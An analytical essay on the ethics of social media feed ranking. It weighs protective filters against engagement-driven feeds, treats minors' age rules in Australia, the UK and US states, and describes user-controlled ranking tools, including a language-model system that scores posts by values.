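| Something tempts her away from her plans | An advertisement reaches her when she feels insecure | Less likely, but the filter may hide material that her plans depend on |
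| She becomes worse at making plans and keeping to them | Comparing herself with others may lower her self-esteem | She may stop trying to shape a feed that she can't change |

The comparison favours protective feeds, though not in every case. A woman who campaigns on housing needs to hear about council meetings, and a default that hides political recommendations makes her campaign harder. On Graff's account, the company doesn't have to know about her campaign, because with so many users it can predict that some will have such commitments. An opt-out greatly reduces the risk if she knows about it.

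The phrase "could have refrained" is less clear when applied to a feed. A company can decline to show Alice an advertisement when she feels insecure, but it has to put the posts in her feed in some order. The sensible reading is that the company is at fault if it could have used a ranking that posed less risk to her autonomy. On that reading, a company that has a good filter for invented stories but leaves it off could also be negligent, so respect for autonomy may sometimes require a protective default.

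Graff doubts that filters would be enough. Moderators can remove general falsehoods, but to stop a feed from exploiting Alice's insecurity they would have to know about it, which would be impractical and would invade her privacy. He also says his examples are illustrations, not proof that these harms are common. One of them is a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which described how the company could work out when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements, and the document is evidence only of what the company thought it could detect.

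### What a filter can keep people from discovering

Brown argues that being authentic requires finding out which desires one endorses, as well as acting on them, and that recommendations can help with this. The BBC journalist Ellie House came to realise that she was bisexual after noticing that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". On Brown's reading, the recommendations prompted House to question her sexuality, and she reached the answer herself rather than taking them as proof.

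A feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that her own behaviour must resemble a conservative's, and she starts to avoid her conservative relatives. In fact, the system chose the posts because of her London neighbourhood. An explanation of the recommendations might have prevented the mistake.

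A protective filter could prevent a discovery like House's without anyone noticing. If the two services had classed sexuality as sensitive and hidden it by default, nothing on them would have prompted her question. The same could happen if she chose everything she saw herself. Brown points out that people who see only what they have asked for are unlikely to come across things they would never have thought to request.

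This suggests that the breadth of a filter matters more than who chose it. Users lose little self-knowledge when a filter hides fabricated news. They can lose much more when it hides a whole subject, such as politics, religion or sexuality, because people often rethink who they are when they come across such things unexpectedly.

### Good ends and hidden means

Sahebi and Formosa argue in *Social Media and its Negative Impacts on Autonomy* (2022) that autonomy depends on abilities and attitudes that people develop with the help of others, such as critical reflection and self-respect. A platform can disrespect a user's autonomy, interfere with her use of it, or weaken the abilities behind it. It can do one of these without the others. For example, a platform that ignores a user's choice disrespects her even if her abilities are as good as before.

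Sahebi and Formosa's examples mostly involve feeds that serve the platform or its advertisers. Facebook researchers created a test account for an imaginary conservative mother, Carol, whose interests included parenting and Christianity. Within days Facebook was recommending conspiracy theories to it. A real Carol might have adopted beliefs that she would reject if she knew how she had come by them. Sahebi and Formosa contrast this kind of steering with nudges that serve people's own interests, such as those toward a good retirement plan.

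But Sahebi and Formosa object to some interventions that have a good purpose, such as the messages Facebook showed users during the 2010 US congressional elections to encourage them to vote. A study of 61 million users found that the messages affected turnout. Sahebi and Formosa call this manipulation because it was covert and exploited people's sense of civic duty. That seems too harsh, since the message appeared openly in the feed and anyone could ignore it, though users didn't know they were part of an experiment. The term fits the hidden demotion of posts much better, because users can't ignore or dispute something they don't know about.

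These accounts of autonomy mainly support objections to engagement-driven feeds. They also support a narrower objection to protective feeds, which applies to filters that users can't see or that cover too much.

Mbioh, in *Beyond Possessive Agency*, would reject how all of them describe the problem. Mbioh argues that users and recommendation systems shape each other so closely that agency arises between them. If so, agency isn't a possession that a platform could take from a user. Part of the case is that systems like TikTok's can predict behaviour such as watch time with more than 90% accuracy. But accurate prediction doesn't show that two parties share a choice, since a waiter may know what a regular customer will order and still have no part in her decision.

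Mbioh has a point about history. After five years on TikTok, the app has partly shaped a woman's tastes, and nobody can give her the tastes she would have had without it. But she can still gain or lose the power to change what the app shows her from now on.

### Power that depends on goodwill

On the republican view of freedom in political philosophy, a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power over her, even if he never uses it. In *Ensuring the Conditions of Agency*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) give the example of a woman who may vote only if her husband permits it. He does, so nobody interferes with her, but she is still unfree because he could have refused. The philosopher Philip Pettit says the absence of interference must be robust, meaning that it must hold however friendly or hostile the powerful person is.

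By this standard, a user who is happy with her protective filter is still in a weak position if the filter depends on the company's goodwill. Facebook demoted posts under Click-Gap for six years and then stopped without giving a reason. Twitter changed owners in 2022, and users who had liked its ranking had no say in who would control the next one.

Brown cites the philosopher Seth Lazar among writers who regard control over what people see as a new kind of social power. In his work on algorithmic power, Lazar holds that such power needs justifying in terms of what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Showing that a filter helps people justifies only what the power is used for. If a company introduces an excellent filter without telling anyone, it still has to explain why it kept the filter secret and why it was entitled to decide.

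Rubel and colleagues, who also defended Click-Gap, are less worried about this kind of power. They think freedom requires both the absence of domination and a good quality of agency, meaning that people form their beliefs and desires competently and without undue influence. In their view, people whom YouTube draws into conspiracy theories are less free mainly because their agency has suffered, not because they are subject to arbitrary power.

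Rubel and colleagues are similarly relaxed about defaults. By default, Uber's app reminds drivers of their earnings goals and lines up the next passenger before the current trip ends. They find these defaults unproblematic because they are visible, the stakes are low and drivers may well want them. Their approval depends on Uber not covertly resetting the defaults or designing the app in a predatory way. They object much more strongly to a bonus scheme under which one driver made 94 trips in about three days to reach "platinum" status.

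That proviso matters for feeds. Instagram once reset its limit on political content, by mistake according to Meta, and Meta's apps in the Netherlands kept undoing people's choice of feed until a court intervened. If a company can undo a user's choice whenever it likes, she is in much the same position as the wife whose husband has so far let her vote. The stakes can be high even if no single post matters much. Diab (2024) argues in *The Case for Mandating Finer-Grained Control Over Social Media Algorithms* that no private company should have enough control over public debate to sway an election.

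Being able to leave gives users some protection, because a platform that fears losing them has a reason to treat them well. But the threat to leave isn't very convincing when leaving is hard to do alone. Sahebi and Formosa point out that people who leave can lose friendships and professional opportunities, so many can't reasonably do it. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, many of the students would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok, but wanted to be paid to quit alone.

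A right of appeal may offer some publishers more protection, but it does little for their readers. When a platform demotes a post for breaking the law or its own terms, the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to give the person who posted it a reason and a way to complain. If a platform wrongly demotes the village newsletter, the editor may at least learn of it, but a reader who would have liked the article about the water supply won't know she missed it.

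Outside enforcement comes closest to what republican theorists want. After the Dutch ruling, users no longer had to hope that Meta would keep their choice of feed, because a court could fine the company if it didn't. The enforcers also need checks, since a minister who decides which feed everyone gets could dominate people too.

This is not an argument for removing protective defaults, because Meta would have just as much power over what people see if it switched them all off.

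### Do protected users lose practice?

Mill thought that people's mental and moral powers, like their muscles, improve only with use. Someone whose platform hides forgeries may likewise become worse at spotting them, and then be easier to fool in a group chat that has no filter. Graff also expects the abilities behind autonomy to decline if people don't use them. Sahebi and Formosa want users to cultivate "epistemic vigilance", the habit of monitoring how content affects their beliefs.

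The worry assumes that seeing false stories gives people useful practice at judging them. But practice usually helps only if people find out how they did, and someone who believes an invented story about a vaccine may never learn that it was false. Sahebi and Formosa also cite the philosopher Neil Levy, who warns that people store a claim in memory separately from its source. Someone could read a story knowing that it was fake and later remember it as something from a newspaper she trusts. Seeing the story might then leave her worse informed, even though she judged it correctly at the time.

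In Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues' 2020 experiment, people who saw fewer posts from untrustworthy sources did not get measurably worse at telling true claims from false ones. This is some evidence that the skill doesn't fade quickly without practice, although the experiment changed most feeds only slightly and might have missed a quick decline. It is little evidence against a slow decline, because a skill built up over years could take much longer than the experiment's three months to fade.

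Engagement-driven feeds may not be a good training ground either. Graff cites a research review that links excessive social media use to attention deficits and poorer memory. The review's finding concerns heavy use rather than a particular ranking, and people who already struggle to concentrate may be more likely to use social media heavily. Still, it doesn't support the idea that an unfiltered feed keeps people mentally sharp.

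A platform that cares about users' skills could choose labels over demotion. With a label, the reader sees both the story and a reason to doubt it, and can compare her own judgment with the fact-checker's. But labels may do less good in other ways. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, demotion was better than labels at reducing hostility between parties.

### One default for everyone

A protective default also requires someone to decide what counts as political, sensational or borderline, and that decision applies to people with very different values. A nurse in Sweden might see abortion as a medical subject and a preacher in Texas might see it as a moral one, but Meta might hide it from both as politics. Sahebi and Formosa argue that self-determination requires a range of content that reflects people's interests and sometimes challenges them. Since most people keep the default, one company's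 definition could reduce that range for many users at once.

Engagement-driven feeds all optimise for the same goal, though they look more diverse because everyone gets a different one. They can also favour one political side. Sahebi and Formosa cite a 2021 internal Twitter study, which found that the personalised timeline amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the left in every country it covered except Germany, six out of seven. Twitter said it didn't know the cause.

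The experiments on protective rankings mostly measured hostility, knowledge and well-being, so they don't show whether a shared default makes people's values more alike. They do give some reason to expect uneven treatment, since Piccardi and colleagues' system flagged a larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats'. One response would be to let people choose whose standards to apply, for example through middleware, which is third-party software that ranks or filters a feed for the user.

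### Is the ranking the company's own speech?

A company might reject the whole discussion by arguing that it is deciding what to publish, as a newspaper does, and not deciding anything for users. An editor who refuses to print horoscopes only because she doesn't want them in her paper isn't being paternalistic.

American law gives this claim some support. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted platforms from removing or demoting users' posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that selecting and ordering posts is a form of expression. Diab explains that she relied on earlier cases, including one in which the Court struck down a law forcing newspapers to print replies. But the Court sent both cases back for more fact-finding without deciding whether the laws were valid, and Diab treats its discussion of free speech as non-binding.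 Several justices, including one who had joined Kagan's opinion, suggested that some algorithms might not express anything.

Kagan's opinion also declined to address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying the platform's own standards. The claim to expression is therefore strongest when a platform demotes content to protect users and weakest when it ranks purely by engagement. A company that demotes vaccine hoaxes is taking a position, but it is harder to find a message in a feed that shows people whatever keeps them watching.

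The claim has some force as a reply to Shiffrin and Quong, since a company can decline to promote something without thinking badly of the people who like it. Adam Mosseri gave a reason of this kind when he said it wasn't Instagram's place to amplify political news. But this reason fits awkwardly with Meta's other explanation, that users had asked for less politics, because a company that ranks posts to express its own views can't also claim to be only following its users' wishes.

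A legal right to expression is also a right against the government. A platform can have this right and still give users cause for complaint, just as a free press can produce a bad newspaper. The right may even strengthen the republican objection, because it limits how lawmakers can check a platform's power. Diab thinks a law dictating an algorithm's contents would probably be unconstitutional in the United States. He is more hopeful about a law requiring platforms to give users a choice of rankings, since a company could still include its own.

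The comparison with a newspaper also works better for recommendations than for posts from accounts that people follow. When Instagram stopped recommending strangers' posts about elections, it withheld only its own recommendation. But Facebook's Click-Gap could demote links from pages that users followed, making them less likely to see posts from publishers they had asked to hear from. That is harder to defend as an expression of the company's own views.

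### Compared with what?

On most platforms, a user without the company's protection would get the engagement ranking, not a feed she chose herself. Suppose a made-up health story would be 40th in her chronological feed. The engagement ranking lifts it to 3rd because people tend to react to such stories, and a protective demotion then lowers it to 60th. Of the 57 places it drops, the first 37 only undo the platform's own promotion. Her complaint about lost agency is most plausible for the remaining 20.

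Chronological order isn't a neutral starting point, so this arithmetic can't settle what the platform owes her. But it does show that a critic shouldn't count all 57 places as interference with her choices. The company also shouldn't take much credit for the first 37, since it had put the story near the top of her feed.

An engagement ranking doesn't take the user's judgment seriously either, though it may seem more respectful than a protective default because it implies no low opinion of her. It treats a click she regrets the same as one she would defend, because both help sell advertising. It is also worse for autonomy on most of Graff's tests, and the same company has power over her either way.

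A company that is open about a protective default can also give a reason for it, such as that a story is false or that most people regret clicking on it, and users can dispute that reason and turn the filter off. This is an advantage over an engagement ranking, which usually rests only on a prediction that a user will react to a post. That prediction can be accurate without giving her any reason to want the post. If the company hides the filter, users can't dispute the reason for it, and they have to trust the company's intentions for the filter as well as for the ranking.

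## Are children and teenagers a different case?

An adult can object to a protective filter on the grounds that her feed is her own business, but few people would give that objection much weight coming from a ten-year-old. Mill limited his harm principle to adults, and most philosophers who object to paternalism toward adults accept a good deal of it toward children. Lawmakers also restrict minors much more than adults. Since December 2025, Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main social media platforms.

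### Why adults may decide for children

Children's judgement is still developing, which is one reason to treat them differently. A ten-year-old who agrees to send a stranger a photograph probably doesn't understand what the stranger could do with it, so even a soft paternalist can stop her, as Mill's bystander stops the man at the damaged bridge. This reason weakens as children grow up, and it applies to some decisions more than others. A 15-year-old may misjudge a stranger's motives but still know which football clips she enjoys.

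The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave another reason in 1980, arguing that children have a right to an open future. A child can't yet exercise an adult's right to choose a career or a religion, but others can violate it in advance by closing off her options. Parents who keep a daughter out of school have already made many of her adult choices for her. Social media can close off options too. A boy who posts a humiliating video of himself at 12 may still have to explain it to employers at 22, and an eating disorder that begins at 13 can do far more damage.

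Feinberg's argument that children have a right to an open future also limits how much adults may filter. A child's future is less open if she never comes across a religion, career or way of life different from her family's. The argument supports hiding posts that promote starvation diets, but it counts against hiding everything about sexuality.

### Parents, companies and states

Parents usually have the best claim to decide for a child. They know her, they live with the consequences, and she can argue with them. Meta doesn't know whether a particular 14-year-old has just lost her grandmother, and it makes money from her attention.

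A company doesn't need a parent's authority to make its product safe. A toy manufacturer can leave lead out of its paint without claiming to know what is best for a particular child. Anika Wells, Australia's communications minister, made a similar comparison with cars, toys and food when she presented the draft duty of care, according to the Prime Minister of Australia. The comparison works for features that are bad for nearly every child, but less well for a filter on political posts, which some parents would want and others would not.

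A state can step in when parents neglect a child, and it can also help parents who can't get what they want alone. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report of the regulator's two-year evaluation, found that 22.6% of parents had felt pressure before Australia's ban to allow what other parents allowed, despite their own concerns. For them, a common rule works like the law limiting working hours in Mill's example. But about a quarter of parents disliked their child being told she couldn't have an account, and the state is overruling these parents as well as their children.

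### A 10-year-old and a 17-year-old

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) covers everyone under 18 but takes their maturity into account. Article 5 says parents should guide a child in a way that fits her "evolving capacities", and Article 12 says her views should count for more as she matures. Australia and the UK have ratified the convention, while the United States has only signed it.

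The psychologists Grace Icenogle, Laurence Steinberg and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They reported in 2019 that the ability to reason through a problem reached adult levels at about 16, but impulse control and related traits kept maturing after 18. A 17-year-old may therefore be able to decide in a calm moment what kind of feed she wants, but have more trouble than an adult putting the phone down at midnight. That favours protections she can change herself. A 10-year-old has less of both abilities, so a setting he can't change makes more sense for him.

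Existing and planned rules draw the lines in different places.

| Rule | What a 14-year-old gets | What a 17-year-old gets | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's Teen Accounts | An account with strict settings | The same content setting | A parent |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976 | An account without a personalised feed | The same | A parent |
| California's 2026 law on under-16s | An account without algorithmic recommendations | Not covered | Nobody |
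| Australia's age rule | No account | An account | Nobody |
| The UK's planned rule | No account | An account with an overnight curfew and autoplay off | Nobody at 14, the user herself at 17 |

### Settings that a parent can relax

Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, limit messages from strangers and mute notifications overnight. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. Meta at first let 16- and 17-year-olds change the settings themselves, but in October 2025 it announced that everyone under 18 would need permission to leave the "13+" content setting. This gives 16- and 17-year-olds less say over what they see than they had under the original rules.

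In April 2025 Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the built-in restrictions. Few teenagers turn on optional safety tools, so turning protections on by default almost certainly makes a difference. But the figure doesn't distinguish families that approve of the settings from those in which the teenager never asked to change them. It also leaves out any 14-year-old who told Instagram she was 19, unless Meta has detected the false age.

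Keeping a protective setting on helps teenagers only if the setting works. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, academic researchers and child safety groups, tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. Eight worked as advertised, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. Meta called the report misleading and said that teenagers with the protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. Some of the groups behind the report were campaigning for stricter laws, but they tested specific tools, so Meta could have responded to the findings on each one.

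In principle, Teen Accounts leave a teenager more agency than the other designs, because she keeps her account and can negotiate the restrictions with her parents. But she still depends on the company, which chooses the settings and can change them again.

### Feeds without personalisation

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2024, lets teenagers keep their accounts but removes the profiled feed unless a parent consents. The state published its detailed rules in July 2026. Vielkind (2026) reports in *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* that platforms may not show minors feeds based on their previous likes and engagement, or send them notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. The rules are due to take effect on January 25, 2027. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, asked a federal judge in November to block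 them, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026).

California's SB 976, also from 2024, likewise requires a parent's consent, and it has got further in the courts. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a federal ruling that a minor's personalised feed is a "mirror" of the user's own interests, not free speech. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that the Constitution doesn't protect an algorithm that predicts what a user will find interesting. The dispute is now before a federal appeals court, where California's attorney general filed his arguments in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

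The ruling addresses a question the Supreme Court left open in Moody v. NetChoice, about feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. The ruling is a reasonable answer to a company that claims the feed as its own expression. But if the feed reflects a teenager's interests, the law keeps her from something she wants to see, and she may have a complaint even if Meta has none. Mackey (2026) makes that complaint for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*. The foundation argues that teenagers have their own right to receive recommended posts from other users without first asking their parents.

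The objection is stronger at 17 than at 13. A father who disapproves of his daughter's politics could refuse consent for that reason, and she would have to wait for her birthday. She could still search for posts and follow any account, so he couldn't use this rule to keep the posts themselves from her. But she would lose help in finding things she didn't know to look for.

In September 2026 California went further for younger users. Lawmakers passed a bill that prohibits platforms from recommending content algorithmically to under-16s, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass 'Addictive' Features Ban* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The law also covers autoplay, and only the state can enforce it, according to Rijo's *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds* (2026). A mother who thinks recommendations are good for her 15-year-old son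 can allow them under SB 976 but not under the new law, so California now needs to justify replacing her judgement as well as his. It could point to parents who feel unable to refuse when every other family has agreed.

There is little evidence that a non-personalised feed is better for teenagers. In the 2020 election experiments, which studied adults, a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on the platforms but otherwise had mixed effects. That reduction may matter more for a 14-year-old who has school in the morning.

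### No account before 16

Since December 10, 2025, Australia has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. The regulator expected the rule to cover ten services, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram. Neither children nor parents face a penalty for breaking it. A platform that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June 2026 the government announced plans to double that maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

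The UK plans to follow on May 26, 2027. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026) announces regulations that will bar under-16s from platforms with infinite feeds or certain other features that keep users engaged, such as displays of likes. The government expects the ban to cover Discord, Pinterest and nine of the ten services on Australia's list. Children will still be able to use messaging apps, educational platforms and music services. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the government plans an overnight curfew and autoplay turned off by default, but they will be able to change both settings. Teenagers in the UK would therefore have a transition period from 16, whereas Australia's account rule ends when they turn 16.

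British ministers cite a consultation in which nine in ten parents backed a ban. The same department's *Fact sheet* (2026) adds that two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should not be allowed to use "at least some" platforms. Someone who would ban only X could agree with that, so the figure is weak evidence of support for a ban on eleven services. Australia's evaluators have not yet asked children whether they support the rule, which is hard to reconcile with Article 12. They did ask children the right age for an account, and the average answer was 13.6, while parents' average for their own child was 15.2.

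### Australia's first year

Meta removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts that it believed belonged to under-16s, according to *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026). A child can have an account on each app or open another after losing the first, so this figure doesn't show how many children stopped using them. Wells said there were "still far too many kids on social media" (Smalley, *Under pressure from Australia*, 2026). The regulator was still investigating whether Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat were complying.

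Surveys give a better idea of how many children left, though the published results cover only the first few months. The eSafety Commissioner surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the rule began and again in March and April 2026.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
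| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

About a fifth fewer children had accounts, but use barely changed. Children can watch content on many platforms without logging in, and some use a parent's or sibling's account. Of those who kept accounts, half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18% said the platform had guessed their age wrongly. Few needed software to disguise their location.

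A smaller study at Australia's University of Newcastle had similar results. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that the researchers followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and found more than 85% of under-16s still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. If use among the younger group would otherwise have risen similarly, the ban had a slightly larger effect than the small decline suggests.

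Children who evade age rules can end up with less protection than before. A 14-year-old who gives her age as 19 gets an adult account instead of a Teen Account, until the platform notices. A child who watches without logging in has no account settings, and the UK says it will stop platforms from offering infinite feeds without a login. Some children also moved to other platforms. Use of Pinterest, which the Australian regulator did not count as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8% of children in the regulator's survey.

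The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a girl who isn't supposed to be on Snapchat has a reason not to tell her mother about a man threatening her there. The eSafety Commissioner found this fall only among parents of girls and of children aged 10 to 12. It also cautions that publicity before the ban may have made parents unusually attentive during the first survey.

Children's sense of what is normal shifted more than their behaviour. One child aged 10 to 12 was a little sad about Australia's ban but said it "took the pressure off having what everyone else has". This is the effect one would hope for if social media is a collective trap, as Bursztyn and colleagues found among college students. But the national debate about the ban may have caused part of the change, since so many children still had their accounts.

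The survey found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or wellbeing. Two-thirds said the rule had not affected them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the rule began, 43.8% had expected a negative effect and 19.3% a positive one.

These results can't settle whether keeping children off social media is good for them, because so few of them left. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a substantial benefit, a 10-percentage-point fall in account holding would raise the average across all 803 children by only about 0.03. The smallest significant change in average scores in the evaluation was 0.09. A harm of the same size could also have been missed. The survey had no comparison group of children in a country without a ban. Later surveys will be more informative if platforms enforce the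 rule better.

### Duties that last until 18

Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act fills some of the gaps left by an age limit for accounts. It applies to services that under-16s may still use, such as games and chatbots, and it protects 16- and 17-year-olds. Users over 16 can also choose their feed, but the duties toward minors apply whether or not anyone makes a choice.

The September draft required services to protect under-18s from design features that are addictive or affect their self-esteem. According to the Prime Minister of Australia, it also listed these kinds of content:

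- material that promotes eating disorders
- hostile ideas about women and gender equality
- pornography
- material that glorifies crime or life-endangering stunts
- material that causes serious mental distress, including abuse and bullying.

Smalley reports that the Act as passed requires stronger protections for under-18s against pornography and against material on suicide and eating disorders. Services must assess their risks in writing every year and flag major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new risks.

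Restrictions on these categories of content need different justifications. A 17-year-old who watches videos about starvation diets is mainly putting herself at risk, so the case for hiding them is paternalist, and an eating disorder may be affecting her judgement. A boy of the same age who watches videos that insult women may be in no danger, and the better reason to restrict them is to protect the girls in his class. The category "hostile ideas about gender equality" is also vague, and it includes material that a sixth-former would need to read for an essay on opponents of women's suffrage.

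These duties leave teenagers more agency than an account ban would, because teenagers can stay on a service and use most of it. But as with adults' posts, fear of fines could lead a company to hide too much, such as recovery stories along with posts that encourage eating disorders.

### Adults have to prove their age

A platform can't treat children differently unless it knows which users are children, so rules for minors also affect adults. New York's rules require large platforms to use outside services to check ages. Users can show a government ID but don't have to. Verifymy, which does such checks, told Vielkind that it can scan a face or look up where an email address has been used, for instance with a mortgage provider or a utility company. A 19-year-old who lives with her parents may have no such record.

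The UK government says many adults won't need a new age check, because they have a credit card linked to their account or opened it more than 16 years ago. The account-age exemption won't help TikTok users, because the app didn't launch internationally until 2017. Other adults may have to let software estimate their age from their face.

Age estimates are sometimes wrong, and stricter checks miss fewer children but wrongly flag more people who are old enough. Suppose that 100 of a platform's 1,000 users are under 16. A check that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else misses 10 children and flags 45 users aged 16 or over. If the platform tightens the check so that it catches 99% but wrongly flags 20%, it misses one child and flags 180 older users. Each of those 180 then has to provide better evidence of their age or lose access.

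An adult who has to prove her age online accepts a burden to protect other people's children, as she does when she shows identification to buy wine, so the check isn't paternalistic towards her. But an online check can create a record linking her name to her account, whereas a shop assistant who looks at her driving licence keeps no copy. That matters to someone who posts anonymously about a violent husband. The burden would be much easier to justify if the rules let a checking service confirm only that a user is over 16 and required it to delete all other information.

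### Young people who lose support

Exclusion also has drawbacks for some of the children it protects. In the Australian survey, a small proportion said they found it harder to communicate or felt less connected. Before the rule took effect, one young worker whose colleagues swapped shifts on Snapchat wondered how to keep up without it. Another child worried about losing touch with people overseas.

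Governments answer that children can still message friends and family. But a gay 15-year-old in a small town may not know anyone he can talk to, and may have found support among strangers who post about the same experience. The UK also plans to protect children from predators by restricting their contact with strangers, but this would make it harder for him to find such a group elsewhere.

Averages can hide a large loss to a few children like him. The Australian survey included no more than 15 trans or gender-diverse children, too few to analyse separately, and the researchers have not yet compared children with disabilities or children in remote areas with the rest. If later surveys show that these groups lose more, a government could license moderated support communities that under-16s may join. Feinberg's argument supports this, because isolation at 15 can also narrow a person's future.

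## Do users do better when they control the feed themselves?

Age limits, protective filters and engagement rankings all let someone other than the user decide what a feed contains. The main alternative is to let users choose for themselves. A platform can give them controls, software can build a feed from what they say they want, or they can subscribe to a feed someone else made. In trials, people got more of what they had asked for, mainly when software left them little to do themselves. Most trials were small, and they provide much less evidence on whether people were better off.

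### From buttons to sentences

Platforms have long offered buttons for rejecting a post. In 2022 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, tested YouTube's buttons with data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The most effective one, "Don't recommend channel", prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube may have changed since then, but the result suggests one reason people rarely use such buttons. Someone who rejects a video about knives and gets another the next day has little reason to press again. Pressing a button also gives the platform little information, since the user may dislike the subject, the presenter or just the shouting.

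Newer controls let users be more specific. Instagram lists topics based on each user's activity and lets the user correct the list. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, the company first tested the list on Reels in October 2025 and later extended it to the Explore page and the main feed.

On October 13, 2026, Facebook began letting users request changes to their feeds in their own words. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that users can add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt. A user could write that she wants to keep her local newspaper but see fewer disaster videos, a request she couldn't make with a single button. Bell (2026), in *Don't like your Facebook feed?*, remarked that Meta wanted to know what people would rather see, "within reason".

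### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

These controls show their limits when a user asks for one thing and then does another. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who researches news recommendation, imagines a woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. The woman reads everything about it for two weeks. The results are reassuring and she moves on, but her feed may keep showing her content about the illness.

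Suppose a user tells Facebook to stop recommending posts about a subject, and a week later she watches a whole video about it that a relative sent her. She hasn't necessarily changed her mind. As Trattner points out, people finish videos because they enjoy them, because the videos frighten them or because they want to check a claim, and watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons.

Meta says a user's instructions can change recommendations within the same session, but also that it combines those instructions with its existing signals. Those signals may include how the user has engaged with similar content, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. A hypothetical example shows how an instruction could wear off. Suppose a user asks not to see videos about an illness. The system had given her an interest score of 4 for the illness, and it recommends any topic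 that scores above 2. Her instruction subtracts 3, leaving 1, so the recommendations stop. Each video about the illness that she finishes then adds 0.5. After three videos her score is 2.5 and the recommendations return, although she never withdrew the instruction.

A platform could instead treat the instruction as a rule that holds until the user lifts it or until a date she has chosen. Trattner wants this for explicit pauses and removals, but accepts that platforms can let users' behaviour change how they apply a softer request to "show less", as long as users know this. He also wants platforms to explain what they will show in place of what is paused or removed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors already recommend that feedback have lasting effects, but following them is voluntary.

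This seems right. The Dutch court held that opening the Reels tab is not a decision to change feeds, and for much the same reason, watching a video is not a decision to cancel an instruction. If a platform suspects that a user has changed her mind, it can ask her. Meta's *User Control* says the company wants people to be "in charge" of the types of content they see, which is hard to reconcile with letting their requests lose effect without notice.

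An expiry date is less of a problem when users know about it. On Threads, a user can write a public post asking the algorithm to change their feed, and the request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Other users can repost it to apply the same request to their own feeds. Three days is about right for a football final, but too short for someone who has just had a miscarriage and doesn't want to see baby clothes.

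### Ranking posts by values

People may care less about the topic of a post than about its spirit. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system for ranking posts by the values they express. It uses 19 basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. The system works in five steps:

1. A browser extension collects posts from the user's own "For You" feed on X.
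2. A language model scores every post on each value, from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed).
3. The user sets a slider for each value, from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A slider she doesn't touch stays at 0.
4. For each post, the software multiplies each value's score by its slider setting and adds up the results.
5. It puts the highest totals first and keeps X's order for ties.

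Suppose a user sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and pleasure to −0.5. The table shows how the system would rank four invented posts.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour organises meals for a sick friend | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A colleague runs a marathon for a hospice | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| A council reports on its flood defences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bar lists its best cocktails | 0 | 0 | 6 | −3 |

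The marathon gets 3 for caring and 2.5 for achievement, and loses 0.5 for pleasure. The council's report expresses concern for public safety, but she left that slider at zero, so the report comes third. If she thinks it should rank higher, she can see which slider to move.

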